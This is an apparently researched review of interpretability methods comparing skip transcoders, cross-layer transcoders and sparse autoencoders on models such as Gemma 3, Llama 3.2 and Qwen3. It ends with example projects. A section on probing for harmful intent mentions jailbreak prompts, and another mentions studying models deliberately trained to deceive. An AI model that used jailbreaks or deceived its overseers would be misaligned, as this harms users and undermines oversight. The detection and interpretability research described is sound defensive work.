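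The skip connection's benefit in very sparse networks may have little practical value. The same report advises researchers to train networks with five to ten times as many active latents as they want in the final graph, then prune the surplus. Researchers who follow this advice would usually avoid networks that sparse.

On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections again lowered reconstruction error, and skip transcoders again had worse replacement scores than plain transcoders with the same error. But the error fell enough that adding skip connections still improved the replacement score overall. The skip transcoders did not match the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

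Lindsey and colleagues believe that skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. The vector entering a layer contains those errors as well as the contributions of latents, and the skip connection carries both forward. Everything it predicts correctly lowers reconstruction error. The replacement score, however, is calculated by tracing the connection's output back to its sources, and the part that began as an error doesn't raise the score. An ordinary latent can pass on errors too, but it reads only one direction in the stream and outputs zero below its threshold, which may filter out much of the noise. Measuring how much of the influence passing through the skip connections begins at error nodes would test this explanation directly.

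Whatever the cause, other experiments also show that reconstruction error is an unreliable guide to the quality of a replacement:

- Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B with its own most active neurons and a trained linear correction. Adding further terms, including a skip connection, improved the reconstruction but did not bring the model's predictions closer to the original.
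- Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B, using 100 prompts. The one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, 0.589, against 0.617 for the best. It also had the most active latents, which the researchers think explains its high rank.

One result in the multi-lab report does favour skip connections. The team tried a form of CLT that needs fewer parameters because its latents share decoder weights. It did about as well as per-layer transcoders of the same size, and adding a skip connection brought it about level with a full CLT. The team was still investigating why, but the result suggests that in some designs, passed-on errors do not cancel the benefit of a skip connection.

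### Results on Gemma 3

Google DeepMind viewed skip connections more favourably when it released a large collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for using skip connections. MLP layers may behave partly linearly, and a linear path can represent the linear part without using up latents. The path can also carry a concept that is spread over several layers, so that the latents describe only what is new at each layer. The team also added skip connections to CLTs, with each linear path running from a layer's input to the same layer's output.

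Skip connections reduced the share of variance left unexplained at a given sparsity in both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The team then built attribution graphs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model should complete the acronym. They ranked the latents by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoders, and adding skip connections reduced the number for both.

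### Can both results be right?

The two teams measured different properties of a graph. The replacement score depends on where influence comes from, while the Gemma curves show how few latents carry it. A skip connection could concentrate influence in fewer latents by replacing those that only copy a concept from layer to layer. But it may also carry errors forward, which would lower the replacement score.

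The choice of model may matter as well. GPT-2 small is older and much smaller than the other two models, which have about a billion parameters and both showed a net benefit from skip connections. If later MLP layers in the larger models carry more information linearly, a skip connection would contribute more, but neither team tested this. Sparsity may also matter. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with only about 10 active latents per layer, which may be sparse enough for the exception found on GPT-2 to apply.

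The GPT-2 result rests on far more evidence than the Gemma graph, which covers a single prompt that could easily be unrepresentative. Together they give reason to doubt that lower reconstruction error alone makes skip transcoders better for tracing circuits, but they don't yet show that skip transcoders are worse on modern models. Google DeepMind has released its transcoders and CLTs both with and without skip connections, so other researchers can compute replacement scores for them on more prompts.

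The case for a substitute that needs less compute also depends on how much compute CLTs need. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open-source library that trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours, on one machine with eight H100 processors. Many research groups can train the better-performing design at this scale. The number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers, so a substitute would be most useful for much larger models. Neither team compared graphs with and without skip connections on models of that size.

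### Problems that a skip connection does not solve

Freezing attention leaves a gap in every graph of this kind. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding what followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, which is the most interesting step in such cases.

Transcoders can also break a general computation into many special cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found latents that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The architecture partly forces this. Before the threshold, a latent's input is the sum of one term for each number, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. With a threshold at zero, a latent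 that fires on both 1+4 and 2+3 must also fire on 1+3 or 2+4, so no single latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Other research suggests that models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation, a structure that a list of special cases does not reveal.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose replacing latents with small linear maps:

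f(x) = Σ φ(et · x − bt) Ut Vt x

The vector et, the bias bt and the activation function φ determine whether map t is active on a token. If it is, the matrix UtVt transforms the whole input, whereas a transcoder's latent would add a multiple of one fixed vector. This also loosens the limit on rank that motivated skip transcoders. The team used matrices of rank 32 to 512, so even one active map can respond to changes in many directions. A skip transcoder applies the same full-rank map to every token.

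On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures reconstructed better at the same sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the real layer's. These results are preliminary, however, and the maps are harder to use in a graph because they have no fixed output direction. The team solves this by training SAEs before and after the layer, using the SAE latents as nodes, and labeling each edge with the maps that carry it. Not all of the maps have a clear meaning.

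### When a CLT leaves out a step

A CLT can also reproduce every output of a model and still misrepresent how the model computes them. This can happen with a toy model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has the neurons ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), one of which equals 1 when a and b differ, and two similar neurons for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which adds these four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only when both XORs are true.

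A CLT trained on this model with enough pressure towards sparsity reconstructs both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. It uses eight first-layer latents, four of which detect the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. These latents write the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting graph shows a one-step lookup, but the real model cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model do use a second-layer latent.

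The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. By this measure, a latent that writes equally strongly to four layers is only twice as long as one that writes to a single layer. Activating a separate latent in each of the four layers would usually incur a larger penalty. TopK training limits only the number of active latents, so it doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors.

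Larger models show signs of the same tendency. When Zhuo and colleagues let training distribute 360 active latents across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the third layer received almost 14 and the last fewer than one, even though early layers are comparatively easy to reconstruct. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, latents in the first two layers make nearly all of the direct contribution to the top prediction, while per-layer transcoders spread it fairly evenly across the layers. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so some of the early concentration may be real.

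Per-layer skip transcoders could not take the same shortcut in the toy model. Their first-layer latents can affect the second layer's predicted output only through a linear map, and no linear map of the first layer's results computes AND. The second layer would therefore need a latent of its own. The graph could still omit an intermediate step that is close to linear, because the skip connection would absorb it.

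## Should researchers still train sparse autoencoders by default?

A transcoder is the better default for MLP outputs because it describes both the output and how the layer computes it. This does not settle whether to use SAEs on the residual stream or attention outputs, where they can do things that transcoders cannot. A researcher who only wants to detect a known concept may not need either.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose made two recommendations but tested only the first, that transcoders should replace SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Some of their baselines are doubtful, but later comparisons give little reason to prefer the SAEs. They also advised researchers who train networks on several layers of a model to use transcoders on the MLP layers rather than SAEs on the residual stream. For this they cited research on how similar the latents of neighbouring layers are.

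### Do residual-stream SAEs repeat each other?

Training SAEs on the residual stream at neighbouring layers may waste compute. The residual stream carries forward the outputs of earlier layers, so most of the latents in the two SAEs may represent the same concepts. An MLP layer's output contains only what that layer adds, so one might expect less overlap there.

In the cited study, *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov paired the latents of residual-stream SAEs at different layers of Gemma 2 2B. They matched latents one to one, choosing the pairs that minimised the total squared difference between the SAEs' weights. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the written explanations of paired latents meant the same thing. Almost none did before about layer 10 of 26. Many did from that layer on, with the similarity fading gradually over about five layers. The researchers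 attribute the poor early matches mainly to the SAEs they used, because the average number of active latents ranged from 59 to 141 across the first five layers, which makes pairing harder.

The study therefore supports the claim of redundancy for later layers, but not the contrast with MLP layers, because it included no networks trained on them. Other evidence suggests the contrast is not sharp. In the Copenhagen example of Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer transcoders needed a chain of latents for one city. When McDougall and colleagues assembled multi-layer networks from single-layer ones, they found latents from different layers often represented roughly the same concept, and they had to filter out the duplicates.

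Redundancy is also a reason to train fewer SAEs. If a latent's meaning lasts about five layers, three or four SAEs could roughly cover layers 10 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Covering the same layers with transcoders would take sixteen, one for each layer.

### Can a skip transcoder describe the whole residual stream?

Paulo and colleagues suggested a way to bridge the two approaches. Adding the identity matrix to a skip transcoder's linear map would turn it into a "residual stream transcoder", which predicts the whole stream after the MLP layer and not just the layer's contribution. If r is the stream before the layer, and the transcoder reads r directly, the prediction is

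r + f(r) = W2 z + (Wskip + I) r + b2

This conversion changes what the network predicts, but its latents still represent the same things. Suppose an early layer writes the concept "France" to the residual stream, and it is still present at layer 12. An SAE trained on the stream there can have an active latent for France. In the converted transcoder, the concept passes through the dense matrix Wskip + I, and a latent for it is active only if one is needed to predict what the MLP layer adds.

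The conversion can also make reconstruction look better than it is. The error stays the same, because r appears in both the target and the prediction, but the stream usually varies more than one layer's output. In a made-up example, an error of 3 leaves 70% of the variance explained if the MLP output has a variance of 10, and 97% if the stream has a variance of 100.

The formula is not exact in practice either, because most models rescale the stream before passing it to the MLP layer. The Llama code in vLLM, a library for serving language models, applies this normalisation first and keeps the unscaled stream separately. EleutherAI's transcoders take the rescaled stream as input. *Sparsify Hooks* (2025), example code by the GitHub user luciaquirke for EleutherAI's training library, sparsify, gives a transcoder the input of whichever module it is attached to, and the folders of EleutherAI's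 *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-skip-transcoder* show that this module is the MLP.

For Llama, the transcoder's input is therefore

x = g · r / rms(r)

where rms(r) is the root mean square of the entries of r, and g is a list of learned scaling factors, one for each entry. Adding the identity matrix to Wskip adds x to the output, not r. If every factor in g is 1, a token whose stream has a root mean square of 2 gets back only half of r, and one with a root mean square of 4 gets a quarter. No fixed matrix can correct this for every token. Gemma models also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which would need a second correction.

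The simple remedy is to leave Wskip unchanged and add r to the transcoder's output, as already happens when a researcher replaces an MLP layer with a transcoder. The sum correctly predicts the stream, but it still doesn't identify what the stream contains.

### What SAEs can do that transcoders cannot

An SAE needs only a set of vectors to reconstruct, so researchers can train one anywhere in a model. EleutherAI's documentation for sparsify, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, includes a command that trains SAEs on the output of every attention layer in GPT-2. A standard transcoder could not replace these SAEs because it takes one token's vector at a time as input, while an attention layer's output also depends on other tokens.

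SAEs on the residual stream also suit questions about what a model represents, regardless of which layers produced it. Several MLP layers and an attention layer may all contribute to a concept in the stream. Setting one transcoder latent to zero removes only one layer's contribution, but an SAE on the stream can have a latent for the combined result.

This may partly explain why Paulo and colleagues could not adapt two kinds of SAEBench test to transcoders. The tests cover unlearning, where researchers try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, and concept erasure, where they try to remove one concept without damaging others. Both involve switching off latents and measuring what disappears. Without results on these tests, the case for transcoders is of little use to researchers who want to edit what a model represents.

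Transcoders can still steer a model. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of transcoder latents in Gemma 3 4B and added the resulting difference to the residual stream. They did this to check circuits they had already traced, a task well suited to transcoder latents.

Google DeepMind recommends a similar division of work for its Gemma 3 collection. The collection covers every layer of ten models, with SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and transcoders with and without skip connections. The models are the base and chat versions of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Only the two smallest sizes have cross-layer transcoders.

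Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs for steering or for finding latents connected to a behavioural trait. It suggests using SAEs from a subset of layers, with about 262,000 latents and 30 to 60 active per token. For tracing circuits, it recommends transcoders with skip connections on all layers, perhaps with only 16,000 latents each to save compute. It calls skip connections "strictly beneficial", which is a stronger claim than the published evidence on attribution graphs supports.

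Neither recommendation involves SAEs trained on MLP outputs, although the collection includes them. The advice therefore matches EleutherAI's first recommendation but not its second.

### Do either of them beat simpler methods?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the field was putting too much effort into SAEs of any design. They had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training).

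The usual method for such a task is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to separate two classes of labelled examples. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count.

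The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

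The SAEs had also lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. A latent for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones suspiciously well, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned the data before training the probes. This probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs.

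Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority because of this experiment, other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and known flaws in SAEs. They turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and debugging odd behaviour.

Their verdict explicitly included transcoders, which they thought were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon". But the experiment used only residual-stream SAEs and a classification task, so it gives no direct evidence about tracing circuits, the main purpose of transcoders.

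Other studies add to the doubts about SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that adding SAE probes to a set of standard probes did not consistently improve results, and that simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in datasets. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. If so, the skip transcoder's lower error is a weak reason to expect better results on practical tasks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

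Sam Marks, who had described the early "MLP stretchers", disputed what the probing experiment proved, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that handle unfamiliar data better. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a small set of understandable concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the large gap still suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, and that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses for them should be easier to find.

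Marks saw more promise in cases where researchers lack labelled data that isolates a concept. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. Researchers can read the latents' explanations to find those for gender and switch them off, without examples in which gender and profession vary separately. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on this task. Another participant doubted that such cases would often arise if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

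The two sides disagreed less about what SAEs are. Marks agreed with another commenter that SAEs are more like clustering methods, which group data in useful ways, than tools for discovering a model's true concepts. On that view, researchers do not have to choose a single best network for every purpose.

### What researchers train in 2026

EleutherAI's own library, sparsify, still trains SAEs on the residual stream by default, and training transcoders requires an extra option. OpenMOSS's library documentation, *Transcoder (Per-Layer Transcoder)*, also treats transcoders as a variant of SAEs. Switching is therefore easy, so difficulty of implementation is probably not why some researchers still train SAEs.

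Work on circuits has moved to transcoders, though not always with skip connections. Yang and colleagues used sparsify to train plain TopK transcoders on all 34 MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B, with 48 latents active per token. They trained on text, captioned images and questions about images. Other groups are trying to make cross-layer transcoders practical. *CLT-Forge* describes a Llama 3.2 1B run in which the stored activations took up about 4 terabytes even after compression, so disk space can be an obstacle as well as computing time.

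Neuronpedia, a platform for browsing latents, still lists SAEs, including some for Qwen 3.5 among its recently updated models. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about inventing new SAE architectures than about large-scale circuit analysis and practical tasks such as debugging strange behaviour. They also say that a full set of SAEs costs much more to train than a probe or a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These examples do not show how common each method is, but they suggest that researchers use SAEs and transcoders for different tasks rather than generally moving from one to the other.

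### Two example projects

Suppose a team wants to know how Gemma 3 4B names the currency of a given city's country. The model may first identify the country and then recall its currency, so the team needs to follow a computation through many layers. The team can download Google DeepMind's transcoders for all 34 layers, starting with the 16,000-latent versions. Because the evidence on skip connections is mixed, it should build the attribution graph both with and without them and compare the replacement scores. If both graphs contain a latent for the country, the team can replace it with one for another country and see whether the currency changes to match. If a 1B model can also answer the question, the team should first try the cross-layer transcoders released for that model.

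Another team wants to flag requests for help with fraud in the same model's chats. It knows the concept and can collect examples, so it should begin with a linear probe on the residual stream. The training data should include harmless questions about fraud, and the team should hold out some datasets and jailbreaks for testing. A released residual-stream SAE can then help check the data. If a latent for punctuation separates the two classes, the team should fix the examples and retrain the probe. The team should consider using SAE latents in the detector itself only if it cannot collect examples that separate fraud from whatever usually accompanies it. Even then, it should compare the latents with a simple search for suspicious words.
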